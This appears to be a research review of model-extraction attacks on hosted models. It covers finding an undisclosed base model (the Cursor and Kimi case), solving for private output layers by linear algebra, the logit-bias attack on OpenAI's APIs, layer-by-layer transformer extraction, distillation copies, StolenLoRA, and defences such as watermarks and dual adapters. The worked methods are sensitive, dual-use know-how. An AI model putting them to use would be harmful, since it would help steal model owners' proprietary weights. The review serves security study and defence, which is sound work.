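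A cheaper method is to compare how many tokens different services bill for the same prompt. Models divide text into tokens differently, so if one service always counts seven more tokens than another, the two probably use the same tokeniser and one adds a hidden seven-token instruction. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (Chen, 2026) set a threshold that perfectly separated 12 pairs of services, then applied it to 12 new pairs. Six of these gave too little data because the services limited requests, refused them or left out the counts. The remaining pairs included four from the same family, and the test recognised two of them. The sample is tiny, but the perfect score on the first 12 pairs was clearly a poor predictor of results on the new ones. A reseller could also change the counts.

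### How the bases of commercial products became known

The known commercial cases became public in simpler ways. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes a series of launches of products that prominent American developers built on Chinese open models. Some companies announce the base, as Harvey did with Tenet, its Kimi-based model. According to *综述｜中国开放权重模型加速融入全球AI产业链* (吴, 2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, the American start-up Cognition and the British start-up Cosine also built their main software-engineering products on Kimi models.

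The best-documented discovery of an undisclosed base model involves Composer 2, a coding model that the American company Cursor launched in March 2026. VentureBeat reported that the announcement did not mention Kimi K2.5, the open model Composer 2 was built on. Within hours, a developer inspecting the traffic between Cursor's software and its servers found a model identifier in plain text, and Cursor then confirmed the base. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), a Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the computation behind the final model went into the base and the rest into Cursor's own training.

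Cursor's technical report, as 吴 describes it, lists continued pre-training, mostly on code, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its attempts. That is much more training than a light adapter needs. Nikolić and colleagues expect such heavy training to weaken behavioural tests, but it did not hide an identifier in a network request.

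Licences can also require developers to disclose the base model. In *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2*, cozypet quotes a clause in the Kimi K2.5 licence that requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to prominently display the name "Kimi K2.5", even if they use a modified version. Composer 2 did not display it. However, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot said that Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership. That agreement may have had its own terms, so the missing name does not prove a breach.

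Political scrutiny has since become another way to find out which base model a company used. Faisal (2026), in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*, reports that two US House committees investigated American companies' use of Chinese models. Cursor told them it would explore phasing such models out. If Cursor does phase them out, anyone who had relied on the old identification would need to identify the base model again.

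An owner who wants to keep the base secret therefore has to prevent leaks through its software, suppliers, licence obligations and answers to regulators, as well as through the model's behaviour. Few companies seem to try, and naming a strong base can even help sell a product, as Harvey's announcement suggests.

### Proof of reuse

The tests that help an attacker also help a developer who suspects that a company has used its base model in breach of the licence. Nikolić and colleagues' main example is a start-up that fine-tunes a published model and claims to have trained its own from scratch. The tests can also help an organisation find products that inherited a flaw from their base model.

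A licensor needs stronger evidence than an attacker because a false accusation can damage an innocent company, while an attacker who picks the wrong base loses some time and money and may notice when the attack fails. If a licensor checks 50 unrelated products with a test that gives a false match 1% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is about 39%. Zhang and colleagues recommend combining Stemma scores with development records and other technical evidence rather than using the scores as the only basis for a claim.

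Developers can prepare better evidence before they publish a base model by training it to respond in a distinctive way to secret prompts, which they can later try on a suspected product. *KinGuard* (2026) reports that light fine-tuning with LoRA completely erased the marks made by one earlier method, Chain&Hash. KinGuard's own marks, which are checked by testing for knowledge of a concept instead of a fixed phrase, remained almost fully detectable after the model was merged with a mathematics model. The marks from *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) remained effective after quantisation and, in most of the models tested, after fine-tuning on new data.

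Neither Nikolić and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when a model's owner tries to evade detection. Stemma draws its questions from a public collection, so an owner could train the model to answer that kind of question differently. Keeping the questions private would make this evasion harder.

### From a family name to an exact checkpoint

All the tests that identify a specific base model can only match it against a list of candidates. This is less of a problem when a company needs a very capable open model, because few exist. It is a serious limitation when the base is an obscure fine-tuned version of a famous model, since there are thousands of these and the attacker's list is unlikely to include the right one.

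A test may point to the right family without identifying the checkpoint, the exact saved weights the owner started from. Wang and colleagues told two versions of InceptionV3 apart, but these had clearly different weights. Chen, Shen and colleagues tried a harder case, in which one candidate was a fine-tuned version of another with a hidden backdoor, a planted response to a secret trigger. They identified the right version for 34 of 54 targets. Stemma treats a pre-trained model, its chat version and their descendants as one group, so a match does not show which one the owner used.

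A model can also pick up behaviour from sources other than its starting weights. 吴 reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, did not start its Inkling model from a Chinese base, but largely followed the architecture of DeepSeek V3 and used text generated by Kimi K2.5 and other open models in its first round of fine-tuning. Inkling might therefore share some of Kimi's behaviour, but an attacker who downloaded Kimi would not have Inkling's starting weights.

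How precisely an attacker must identify the base model depends on what they plan to do next. To train a copy on the target's answers, they can start from a related model, though the copy will be somewhat worse. To solve for a private output layer, they need the exact vector that enters it, and a neighbouring checkpoint produces a different one. An attacker with access to the hardware may also be able to identify the base from the timing of the model's calculations.

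## Can the private layer be solved for exactly?

If the private part is a new output layer on a frozen base, an attacker who knows the base can solve for that layer exactly with linear algebra and a modest number of queries. The method is much less accurate if the owner fine-tunes the base as well. In 2026, researchers found ways to recover layers inside a language model, but these need access that ordinary services do not give.

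### Solving for an output layer

The attack on a new output layer comes from Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues (2021), in *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models*. They call it "grey-box" because the attacker can see inside the public base but can only query the private layer. For a text classifier with m possible answers, the output layer computes

z = Ay + b

where y is the final hidden representation, a vector of n numbers, and z is the list of m logits. The private part consists of the matrix A, which has m rows and n columns, and the m biases in b.

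If the base is frozen, the attacker can compute y for any text, then send the same text to the target and receive z. Each query gives one linear equation per answer, in which only the weights and biases are unknown.

Earlier algebraic attacks had to choose the vector that entered the layer. To read off one column of A, the attacker would raise one entry of y by 1 and record how the logits changed. With a language model, this requires a text whose hidden representation is exactly y with that entry raised, and such a text may not exist. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues show that the attacker only needs to know the vectors. Each answer has n weights and one bias, so n + 1 queries are enough as long as no equation is a linear combination of the others. They prove that randomly drawn vectors meet this condition with probability 1. The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of answers, because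 each query gives one equation per answer.

Real hidden representations are not uniformly random, so some equations may nearly repeat others. Small rounding errors can then cause large errors in the weights. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues therefore send extra queries and take the least-squares solution, which is the weights that come closest to satisfying all the equations.

The extra queries also let the attacker check whether they have the right base. With n + 1 queries, the equations nearly always have a solution, even if the attacker has the wrong checkpoint. With more queries, they will rarely have an exact solution unless the checkpoint is right and the owner left it frozen.

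### What probabilities hide

Most services return probabilities instead of logits. The logarithm of the probability of answer i is

log p_i = z_i − log(e^z_1 + ... + e^z_m)

The last term is the same for every answer, so it disappears when the attacker subtracts one log-probability from another:

log p_i − log p_1 = (a_i − a_1)·y + (b_i − b_1)

Here a_i is the row of A for answer i. The attacker can solve for the differences between rows, but not for the rows themselves, because adding the same vector c to every row adds c·y to every logit and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Adding one constant to every bias also leaves them unchanged.

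For example, suppose the hidden representation has two numbers and there are two possible answers. Let w₁ and w₂ be the differences between the answers' weights, and d the difference between their biases. The attacker sends three texts.

| Hidden representation | log p_2 − log p_1 | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | w₁ + d = 1 |
| (0, 1) | −4 | w₂ + d = −4 |
| (1, 1) | −2 | w₁ + w₂ + d = −2 |

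Adding the first two equations gives w₁ + w₂ + 2d = −3. Subtracting the third leaves d = −1, so w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −3.

The attacker can now predict the target's response to any other text. For a hidden representation of (3, 1), the difference in log-probabilities is 2 × 3 − 3 × 1 − 1 = 2, so the target gives answer 2 a probability of 1/(1 + e^-2), or 88%. The owner's layer might have weights (3, 4) and bias 1 for answer 1, and weights (5, 1) and bias 0 for answer 2. The attacker's version could have zero weights and bias for answer 1, and weights (2, −3) and bias −1 for answer 2. Both layers give the same probabilities for every input, so the attacker does not need to know which one the owner trained.

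In this example, the third query would be wasted if its text had the representation (0.5, 0.5), halfway between the other two. Its equation would be the average of theirs, so the attacker could not separate the bias from the weights and would have to send another text.

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and ten answers, 4,097 suitable queries would determine all 36,873 differences. But the attack needs a probability for every answer. A label shows only which logit was largest, so it gives inequalities instead of equations.

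### Results on frozen and fine-tuned bases

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues tested the attack on two versions of BERT. BERT-base has 12 layers and 768 numbers in its hidden representation, and BERT-small has four layers and 512 numbers. They used two tasks, SST-2, which is to decide whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative opinion, and MNLI, which is to classify the relation between two sentences into one of three types. They trained some targets with the base frozen and others with every layer fine-tuned, then measured each copy's agreement with its target.

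| Task and base | Queries, frozen | Target accuracy, frozen | Agreement, frozen | Queries, fine-tuned | Target accuracy, fine-tuned | Agreement, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, BERT-base | 769 | 75% | 100% | 1,821 | 91% | 83% |
| SST-2, BERT-small | 513 | 70% | 100% | 1,821 | 87% | 79% |
| MNLI, BERT-base | 1,536 | 43% | 100% | 3,456 | 83% | 44% |
| MNLI, BERT-small | 1,024 | 45% | 100% | 3,584 | 77% | 44% |

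(The paper's own table appears to swap the query counts for the two frozen MNLI targets. The counts above follow its text, which gives twice the number of dimensions.)

The copies of the frozen targets were perfect, but those targets were poor classifiers. They scored 75% on SST-2 and 43% on MNLI, where guessing would score about 50% and 33%, so few owners would deploy them. Fine-tuning the whole base made the targets much more accurate but much harder to solve for.

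Owners can't always count on this, because some bases work well when frozen. For example, the image classifier that Raj and Varma built on ViT-L/16 was highly accurate with only a new last layer. An owner with a strong base and a simple task may see no reason to train anything else, and the attack works best in that case.

The attack is also hard to detect. Atli and colleagues' filter caught queries unrelated to the target's task, but this attack works with ordinary texts of the kind a customer would send. A business customer could send 769 short reviews without looking unusual. Ordinary texts also made better copies than nonsense strings. On a fine-tuned BERT-base target for SST-2, 1,536 task-specific queries gave 81% agreement on the task's own sentences, compared with 63% for the same number of nonsense strings.

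### Why fine-tuning the base spoils the equations

If the owner fine-tunes the base, the public version no longer produces the vectors that enter the private layer. Write g₀(x) for the public base's hidden representation of a text x, and g(x) for the target's. The true logits are

z = A·g₀(x) + b + A·(g(x) − g₀(x))

The attacker knows g₀(x) but not the last term, which changes from text to text. If fine-tuning had only stretched or rotated every text's representation in the same way, the least-squares solution could absorb the change into A. It cannot absorb changes that depend on the text in a more complicated way, and extra queries do not remove them. This fits the results on MNLI, where agreement improved only slowly with more queries.

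The damage depends on how much the owner changed the base. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues varied the learning rate for the base's layers, which sets the size of each training step. Agreement between the copy and the target was 100% with a frozen base and fell as the learning rate rose. The copy's accuracy rose slightly at first, because the target was improving, and then fell too.

The paper notes that its algebraic attack reached 83% agreement on SST-2 with only 1,821 queries, while the best method of training a copy used 67,349 and scored about 10 points higher. That comparison overstates the attack's advantage in queries. In a later experiment, a copy trained on 1,536 answers agreed with another fine-tuned BERT-base target on 91.6% of inputs. The targets were not identical, but on this task ordinary training seems to do better with a similar number of queries. On MNLI, both methods were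 close to guessing with so few queries.

### Combining algebra with a trained copy

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues' hybrid attack is meant to correct the equations. The attacker first fine-tunes the public base on the target's probabilities, as in Krishna and colleagues' attack, which should bring its hidden representations closer to the target's. The attacker then uses this copy to compute the vectors, solves for an output layer by least squares, and replaces the copy's trained output layer with the solution. This second stage needs no more queries because the equations reuse answers the attacker already has.

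The replacement can help because least squares fits the target's log-probabilities directly, whereas training adjusts the output layer to reduce a measure of prediction error plus a penalty on large weights.

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues compared the hybrid attack with training alone on three tasks and six base models. When the number of queries was a tenth the size of the owner's training set, the hybrid copy was at least as accurate in 17 of the 18 cases and agreed with the target at least as often in 15. The largest gains were for DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, on MNLI, where accuracy rose from 61.3% to 64.3% and agreement from 65.4% to 69.4%.

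Most gains were much smaller, with a median of 0.3 points in accuracy and about half a point in agreement. With only twice as many queries as dimensions, the hybrid attack usually did worse than training alone. In the worst case, a copy of a news classifier built on the base RoBERTa, agreement fell from 91.7% to 81.9%. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues think the copy's hidden representations were still too inaccurate for the algebra to help. So when the owner has fine-tuned the base, most of the attack's success comes from training the copy, and solving for the last layer afterward takes little extra work.

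### Output layers when the base is unknown

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered output layers from commercial language models without any prior knowledge of the weights. A language model's output layer has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and it expands a short hidden vector into a much longer one. In Meta's LLaMA models, for example, the hidden vector has between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers, and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens.

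Put the logits for many prompts side by side as the columns of a matrix Q, and the hidden representations for the same prompts as the columns of H. If W is the output layer, then

Q = WH

If the hidden representation has h numbers, Q can have at most h independent columns, however many prompts the attacker sends. Counting the independent columns therefore reveals h. On the open model Pythia-1.4B, the count stopped rising at 2,048, which is the true size of the model's hidden representation.

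The same matrix also reveals W, but only up to an unknown transformation. For any invertible matrix G with h rows and h columns,

WH = (WG)(G^-1 H)

so the attacker cannot tell W from WG. The freedom resembles that of the two factors in a LoRA adapter, but here it matters more. An attacker who has WG but not the rest of the model does not know which hidden representations to feed into it.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried the attack on five of the company's models. They recovered the whole output layer of two small models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12, and found that the models' hidden representations had 1,024 and 2,048 numbers. With the best choice of G, the typical error in a weight was at most 0.0007. For one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, they recovered only the size of the hidden representation, for $200, and estimated that recovering the full layer would cost about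 $2,000. OpenAI confirmed that the sizes were correct.

If the base were known and frozen, the attacker could compute H, and Q = WH would then have a single solution for W, apart from the common shift, which can't be recovered from probabilities. Carlini and colleagues describe their method as quite similar to the one by Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues.

The public base also makes the stolen layer useful, because an attacker can combine the two into a working copy of the model. By contrast, ada's output layer is only a small part of a private model, and Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning it.

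If an owner trains adapters inside the network and leaves the base's output layer unchanged, W is public. An attacker who obtains full logits can then solve the equation for H, the fine-tuned model's final hidden representations. H brings the attacker one layer closer to the adapters but doesn't reveal them directly, because they act earlier in the calculation.

### How providers responded

The attack on OpenAI's models relied on two features of its interface. One returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens. The other, called logit bias, let customers raise or lower the scores (logits) of chosen tokens, for example to stop a model from using a certain word. By raising different tokens in turn, Carlini and colleagues could bring any token into the top five and reconstruct the full list of logits. Recovering ada's layer still took up to 20 million queries because each query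 revealed only a few logits.

Before publishing, Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies about the attack, and OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block it or make it more expensive. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) describes the same weakness but argues that the size of the hidden representation is of little use to a competitor, and that customers can use the leak to notice when a provider has changed a model. On this view, providers had no need to change their interfaces.

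The changes did not remove the information completely. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes an OpenAI interface that still offered logit bias but gave the log-probability of only the most likely token. A customer could still work out another token's log-probability by searching for the smallest bias that made the model choose it, which takes several queries per token.

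Carlini and colleagues had already measured how many queries attacks need when they use logit bias without any log-probabilities. The best needed 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 for the attack they ran on OpenAI's models, so the change multiplied the number of queries by about 15. Providers could also add noise to the logits, as *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes.

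### Attention layers

Output layers are unusually easy to recover because only one matrix multiplication separates the final hidden representation from the logits. According to *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026), this is why one round of linear algebra is enough, and harder mathematics could become necessary only when an attack involves more than one layer. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond the output layer.

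The inner part of a language model is a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each token's vector separately. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) proved that an attacker can solve exactly for a simple attention layer if it stands alone.

Their layer has a single attention head. The head scores every vector x in a sequence by x·Wq, where q is the last vector and W is a private matrix, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. It then takes the weighted average of the vectors and outputs its dot product with a private vector v. A lone vector always has weight 1, so if vectors have d numbers, d queries with one vector each reveal v.

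To find W, the attacker sends two vectors, u + q followed by q. The output is

s = q·v + α(u·v), where α = 1 / (1 + e^-(u·Wq))

The attacker knows everything except α, so it can solve for α. Suppose q·v is 1, u·v is 2 and the output is 2.5. Then α is 0.75, and u·Wq is log(0.75/0.25), or about 1.10. This is a linear equation in the entries of W. Tramèr and colleagues used the same step for logistic regression in 2016. The attacker can recover the whole matrix with d² such queries.

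If W has a low rank r, Bhattamishra and colleagues' method needs on the order of r × d queries instead of d². They were considering attention heads that are narrow by design, but the argument should also apply to a LoRA adapter on a known base. The attacker could compute u·Wq for the public matrix and subtract it from the measured value, leaving an equation that involves only the adapter's low-rank change. At rank 16 and d = 4,096, r × d is about 65,500, while d² is about 16.8 million. The actual number of queries would be some multiple of these figures. Nobody appears to have tried this on an adapter.

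Real attention layers have many heads, and the attacker sees only the sum of their outputs. Bhattamishra and colleagues showed that the individual heads cannot always be recovered. If two heads have the same W, for instance, only the sum of their vectors v affects the output. In *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, Kim and Kim (2026) merge such heads, which leaves the layer's function unchanged. They then vary the number of copies of one vector in the sequence. Each head's output changes differently with the number of copies, which lets them separate the heads' contributions to the sum.

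For H distinct heads, their method takes exactly 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries. A layer with 32 heads and d = 4,096 would need about 2.1 billion. The proof also assumes exact outputs. Kim and Kim show that, under certain conditions, small errors in the outputs cause proportionally small errors in the weights, but when two heads are very similar, the errors in the weights can be enormous.

### Feed-forward layers and whole blocks

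Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, recovered the type of feed-forward layer that many current language models use. It computes

y = W_o(σ(W_g x) ⊙ W_u x)

where σ is a fixed non-linear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Shi and Fu send groups of slightly different inputs to measure how the output curves, which reveals the directions of the rows of W_g. Comparing the outputs for x and −x then separates the remaining unknowns.

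The attack was tested on layers cut out of small open models. On six layers of Qwen3-0.6B, the median error in the recovered layer's output was less than one part in 100,000, although only 128 of the 1,024 outputs were recovered. These tests used 64-bit arithmetic. When a Qwen layer ran in the 16-bit format used to store its weights, the median error rose to 4.6%, and only 2.19% of the recovered weights matched the originals exactly. The main runs used between 9.9 million and 28.5 million queries, which would take 27 hours to 33 days at 10 to 100 milliseconds per query.

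In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* (3 December 2026), Zheng, Chen and Dong extended extraction from separate layers to a complete block. They first estimated the combined effect of the attention heads, then recovered the feed-forward layer, separated the heads, and finally adjusted all the weights together. Recovering their largest block, which had just over a million parameters, took less than half a query per parameter. The recovered block's output error was at most 0.82% in the least precise 16-bit format. These were small artificial blocks, with vectors of 256 numbers, so the method may not work as well on trained models of ordinary size.

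Zheng and colleagues also describe a November 2026 attack by Lin and colleagues on small artificial models with several layers. The attack uses extremely precise arithmetic and requires the final inner vector for every token.

| Study | What it recovers | What the attacker sends | What the attacker sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattamishra and colleagues | One attention head | Sequences of any vectors | One precise number |
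| Kim and Kim | Several attention heads | Sequences of any vectors | One precise number |
| Shi and Fu | A feed-forward layer | Any vector | The layer's full output vector |
| Zheng and colleagues | A complete block | Sequences of vectors up to a set length | The block's output vector for the last token |

### What stands between these results and a deployed model

Customers of an ordinary service send text, and the model replaces each token with one of a fixed set of vectors, so customers cannot send arbitrary vectors. They also cannot see a block's output, only the text or few probabilities that result after all the later blocks have acted on it. Shi and Fu state that their work is not an attack on a complete model through its interface, and that nobody has yet found how to work out one block's response from the final output.

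All four studies treat every weight as secret, so none shows how much a public base would help. A public base would remove some of these obstacles. If the owner changed only the upper layers, the attacker could compute the exact vectors that enter the first private layer. But owners often put adapters in many layers, and then every private layer after the first receives inputs that depend on the private layers below it.

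An attacker would have the best chance if the owner had retrained only the top block. The attacker could compute the block's inputs from the public layers beneath it. Given full logits, the attacker could also work back through the public output layer to the block's output vector, except for its length, which the final normalisation step removes. But the 2026 methods require freely chosen inputs to the private block, which the attacker would not have here. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues removed that requirement for a single linear layer, but no comparable exact method exists for a whole block, so the attacker would have to fit the block by training it on the target's answers.

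## Does training a copy on the same base beat ordinary distillation?

An attacker who cannot solve for the private weights can still train a copy on the target's answers. Starting from a pre-trained model helps a great deal. The attacker may not need the owner's exact base, because a stronger base sometimes makes a better copy than the matching one. Knowing how the owner built the adapter has not so far reduced the number of queries needed.

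### Copies of models built on BERT

Krishna and colleagues made their targets by fine-tuning BERT-large on four language tasks, and gave their attacker the same public model. The tasks were SST-2, MNLI, SQuAD (finding the answer to a question in a paragraph) and BoolQ (answering a yes-or-no question about a paragraph). Some queries were random words from Wikipedia's vocabulary, and others used real Wikipedia text. When a task needed two pieces of text, the attacker made them overlap, for example by building the question from words in the paragraph.

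The table gives accuracy, except for SQuAD, where it gives F1, a score that allows partial credit for an answer that overlaps with the right one. The costs are estimates based on Google's prices at the time.

| Task | Queries | Cost | Target | Copy, random words | Copy, Wikipedia text | Agreement, Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% | 94.9% |
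| MNLI | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| SQuAD | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 | 86.6 |
| BoolQ | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | training failed | 66.8% | 72.5% |
| BoolQ, 50 times the queries | 471,350 | $516 | 76.1% | not reported | 72.7% | 84.7% |

The attack was cheap. On SST-2, the copy trained on Wikipedia text was still 89.6% accurate with a tenth of the queries shown in the table. On MNLI, the copy reached only 79.3% even with 3.9 million queries, well below the target. A model trained on a tenth of the owner's real examples, about 39,000, reached 81.9%. An attacker with that many correctly labeled real examples would therefore have done better to train on them than to copy the target.

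Nonsense queries are of limited use because the target's answers to them are partly accidental. Krishna and colleagues trained five SQuAD targets that differed only in their random seeds. The targets' average pairwise agreement score was 90.4 on real questions, 53.0 on Wikipedia text and 41.2 on random words. Copies improved a lot when the attacker trained only on the queries where the five targets agreed most. A real attacker has only one target, so they would need some substitute for the other four to select queries this way.

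Krishna and colleagues also varied the two sides' bases, using Wikipedia queries. BERT-base is a smaller version of BERT-large.

| Owner's base | Attacker's base | Copy's accuracy on MNLI | Copy's score on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | BERT-large | 77.8% | 86.1 |
| BERT-base | BERT-large | 76.3% | 84.2 |
| BERT-base | BERT-base | 75.7% | 83.0 |
| BERT-large | BERT-base | 72.5% | 81.2 |

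Matching the target's base helps somewhat. An attacker using BERT-base made a better copy of a BERT-base target than of a BERT-large one, by 3.2 points on MNLI, even though a BERT-large target would normally give better answers to learn from. But when the target was BERT-base, an attacker did slightly better by starting from the stronger BERT-large than by matching the target.

XLNet-large, a public language model from outside the BERT family, also made a better copy of a BERT-large target than BERT-large did, scoring 89.2 on SQuAD compared with 86.1. XLNet scored 2.2 points higher than BERT-large when both were trained on the owner's real data, so most of its advantage as a copy probably comes from being a stronger model in general.

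Removing pre-training did much more damage than changing the base. Krishna and colleagues trained QANet, a small network that started with ready-made word vectors but otherwise random weights, so it had to learn the language as well as the task. It scored 79.5 when it learned from the target's answers to real SQuAD questions, but only 58.9 when it learned from the target's answers to the Wikipedia queries. For BERT-large, replacing the real data with Wikipedia queries and the target's answers lowered the score by only 4.5 points.

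### Stronger bases for image classifiers

Differences in the targets' accuracy may explain much of the gap that Raj and Varma found between modern and older bases. Their tests on fully fine-tuned targets support this explanation. The table gives each target's agreement with a ViT-L/16 copy trained as before. The ResNets are the older models.

| Target's base | Animals and vehicles, frozen base | Animals and vehicles, fully fine-tuned | Indoor scenes, frozen base | Indoor scenes, fully fine-tuned | Everyday objects, frozen base | Everyday objects, fully fine-tuned |
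|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 73.2% | 90.9% | 40.2% | 41.3% | 46.2% | 44.6% |
| ResNet-101 | 75.4% | 93.1% | 36.7% | 49.5% | 56.8% | 61.7% |
| ViT-S/16 | 82.3% | 94.0% | 49.7% | 56.0% | 54.2% | 62.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.1% | 91.1% | 46.8% | 54.0% | 54.7% | 57.0% |
| ViT-L/16 | 94.3% | not tested | 60.5% | not tested | 62.9% | not tested |

Full fine-tuning nearly eliminated the gap of almost 18 points between ResNet-18 and ViT-B/16 on animals and vehicles. The ResNet-18 target's accuracy rose from 80.7% with a frozen base to 96.5% with full fine-tuning, and its copy became correspondingly closer to it. Raj and Varma conclude that targets on the newer bases remain easier to copy after full fine-tuning, but this was true only for indoor scenes. On the other two tasks, ResNet-101 was easier to copy than ViT-B/16.

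Only the frozen ViT-L/16 target used exactly the same base as the copy. Agreement between copy and target was 13.7 points higher for it than for ViT-B/16 on indoor scenes and 8.2 points higher on everyday objects. The ViT-L/16 targets were also 4.6 and 6.5 points more accurate, respectively, so the shared base explains at most part of the higher agreement.

The attacker's choice of base also had a large effect. Against a frozen ViT-B/16 target for indoor scenes, a copy built on ResNet-34 reached 25.4% agreement, while one built on ViT-L/16 reached 46.8%. But against the weaker targets, ResNet-34 copies sometimes matched or beat copies built on newer models.

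### How StolenLoRA copies an adapter

An attacker who copies an image classifier needs relevant images, and the owner's are private. StolenLoRA, the attack by Wang and colleagues, generates them from the names of the classifier's classes, which a service's customers can usually see. The fuller of its two versions works as follows.

1. A language model turns each name, such as a species of bird, into varied descriptions of a picture, with different backgrounds, poses and lighting. An image generator then draws them.
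2. The attacker trains a first adapter on a small set of these pictures, using the name in each description as the label. This step needs no queries.
3. The attacker generates more pictures and runs them through the copy. When the copy confidently gives the name in the description, the attacker accepts that name as the label, again without a query.
4. Among the other pictures, the attacker picks those on which the copy is least confident and sends them to the target.
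5. The attacker retrains the adapter on both groups and repeats the last two steps until the queries run out.

Some labels will be wrong, because the generator may have drawn the wrong bird. The attacker therefore lets each label move gradually towards the copy's own prediction:

q_new = μq_old + (1 − μ)p

where q is the label as a list of probabilities, p is the copy's prediction and μ sets how slowly the label changes. This reduces the damage from a wrong label, though it could also reinforce the copy's own mistakes. In the simpler version of StolenLoRA, the attacker skips the selection and sends generated pictures to the target at random.

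The five targets were rank-4 adapters on ViT-Base, a public image model. The attacker also trained rank-4 adapters, either on the same base or on a different version of ViT-Base. For comparison, Wang and colleagues ran Knockoff nets, the older attack that uses ordinary photographs, with the same limit of 10,000 queries. The table shows each copy's accuracy as a percentage of the target's, which they call the attack success rate.

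| Target's task | Target's accuracy | Knockoff nets, same base | StolenLoRA, same base | Knockoff nets, different base | StolenLoRA, different base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 88.1% | 80.5% | 83.1% | 7.7% | 56.9% |
| Everyday objects | 94.5% | 90.7% | 94.5% | 43.8% | 68.8% |
| Indoor scenes | 85.5% | 92.6% | 96.6% | 48.9% | 76.1% |
| Food | 91.1% | 90.6% | 88.5% | 15.9% | 48.9% |
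| Flowers | 98.7% | 77.3% | 88.7% | 14.4% | 62.0% |

According to the paper's abstract, the success rate is up to 96.60% "even in cross-backbone scenarios", meaning with different bases. But in the paper's results, the copy on the same base reached that rate, and the best copy on a different base reached 76.09%.

On the same base, StolenLoRA did only 2.6 to 4.0 points better than ordinary photographs in three tasks and slightly worse on food. Its careful choice of queries didn't always help, since the simpler version made better copies of the bird and flower classifiers, reaching 95.0% of the target's accuracy on flowers. Selection helped more on the different base, where it beat random queries in all five tasks.

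### Why the gap between bases is hard to interpret

The two bases in this experiment also differed in quality, so the fall from 83–97% to 49–76% doesn't by itself show that an owner could protect an adapter by hiding which base it uses. The owner's version of ViT-Base was trained on ImageNet-21k, which has about 14 million labelled pictures in 21,841 categories. The attacker's alternative was trained on about 1.2 million pictures from ImageNet-1k, without their labels, by filling in hidden parts of each picture. A small adapter has much more to learn when its base has never been trained to sort pictures into categories.

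Other experiments also suggest that the alternative base was poorly suited to this purpose, because they make the fall to 7.7% on bird species hard to explain by mismatch alone. Atli and colleagues' copy of a traffic-sign classifier lost only a few points when the attacker's pre-trained model differed from the owner's. Krishna and colleagues' copy improved when they switched its base from BERT to XLNet.

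A better test would keep the attacker's base fixed and change the owner's, as Krishna and colleagues did with their two sizes of BERT. It would also help to know how accurate the alternative base becomes when trained on the owner's real data. Wang and colleagues trained such a model for another experiment, but they reported how much its predictions differed from the target's rather than how accurate it was. The predictions differed more on unrelated web pictures than on pictures from the target's task. A copy built on another base may therefore perform the target's task well but still behave differently from the target on unusual inputs, which matters to an attacker who wants to find the target's mistakes.

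The success rate also includes what the attacker could have learned without the target. The generated pictures come with labels, and the base already encodes a lot about birds and flowers. The results table doesn't include a copy trained on those labeled pictures without querying the target, so it doesn't show how much the target's answers added. Shafran and colleagues raised the same concern about attackers who already have relevant data.

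### Labels only, and a defence with two adapters

Hiding the probabilities gave the owner limited protection against StolenLoRA. When the attacker saw only labels, the simpler version's copy of the bird classifier on the same base fell from 75.4% accuracy to 67.0%. Atli and colleagues' copy of a bird classifier had lost far more accuracy, but their attacker used unrelated photographs, and a label probably reveals more when the picture shows a bird. On the different base, labels sometimes worked better than probabilities. The accuracy of the copy of the everyday-objects classifier rose from 51.8% to 56.7%, perhaps because the copy could no longer imitate the target's exact confidence on unrealistic pictures.

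Wang and colleagues also tried a defence in which the owner trains two adapters, A and B, and picks one at random to answer each query. Training minimises

L(A) + L(B) − λ × KL(A‖B)

where L measures an adapter's errors on the task, KL measures how far apart the two adapters' probabilities are, and λ sets how much weight the difference gets. Both adapters should do the job well while disagreeing as much as possible, so the attacker's training data becomes inconsistent.

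On the bird classifier, this defence cut the accuracy of a copy trained with Knockoff nets on the same base from 70.9% to 20.8%. The simpler version of StolenLoRA lost 23.0 points. The defence worked much less well against the fuller version, the stronger attack, which lost only 9.6 points and still reached about 64%.

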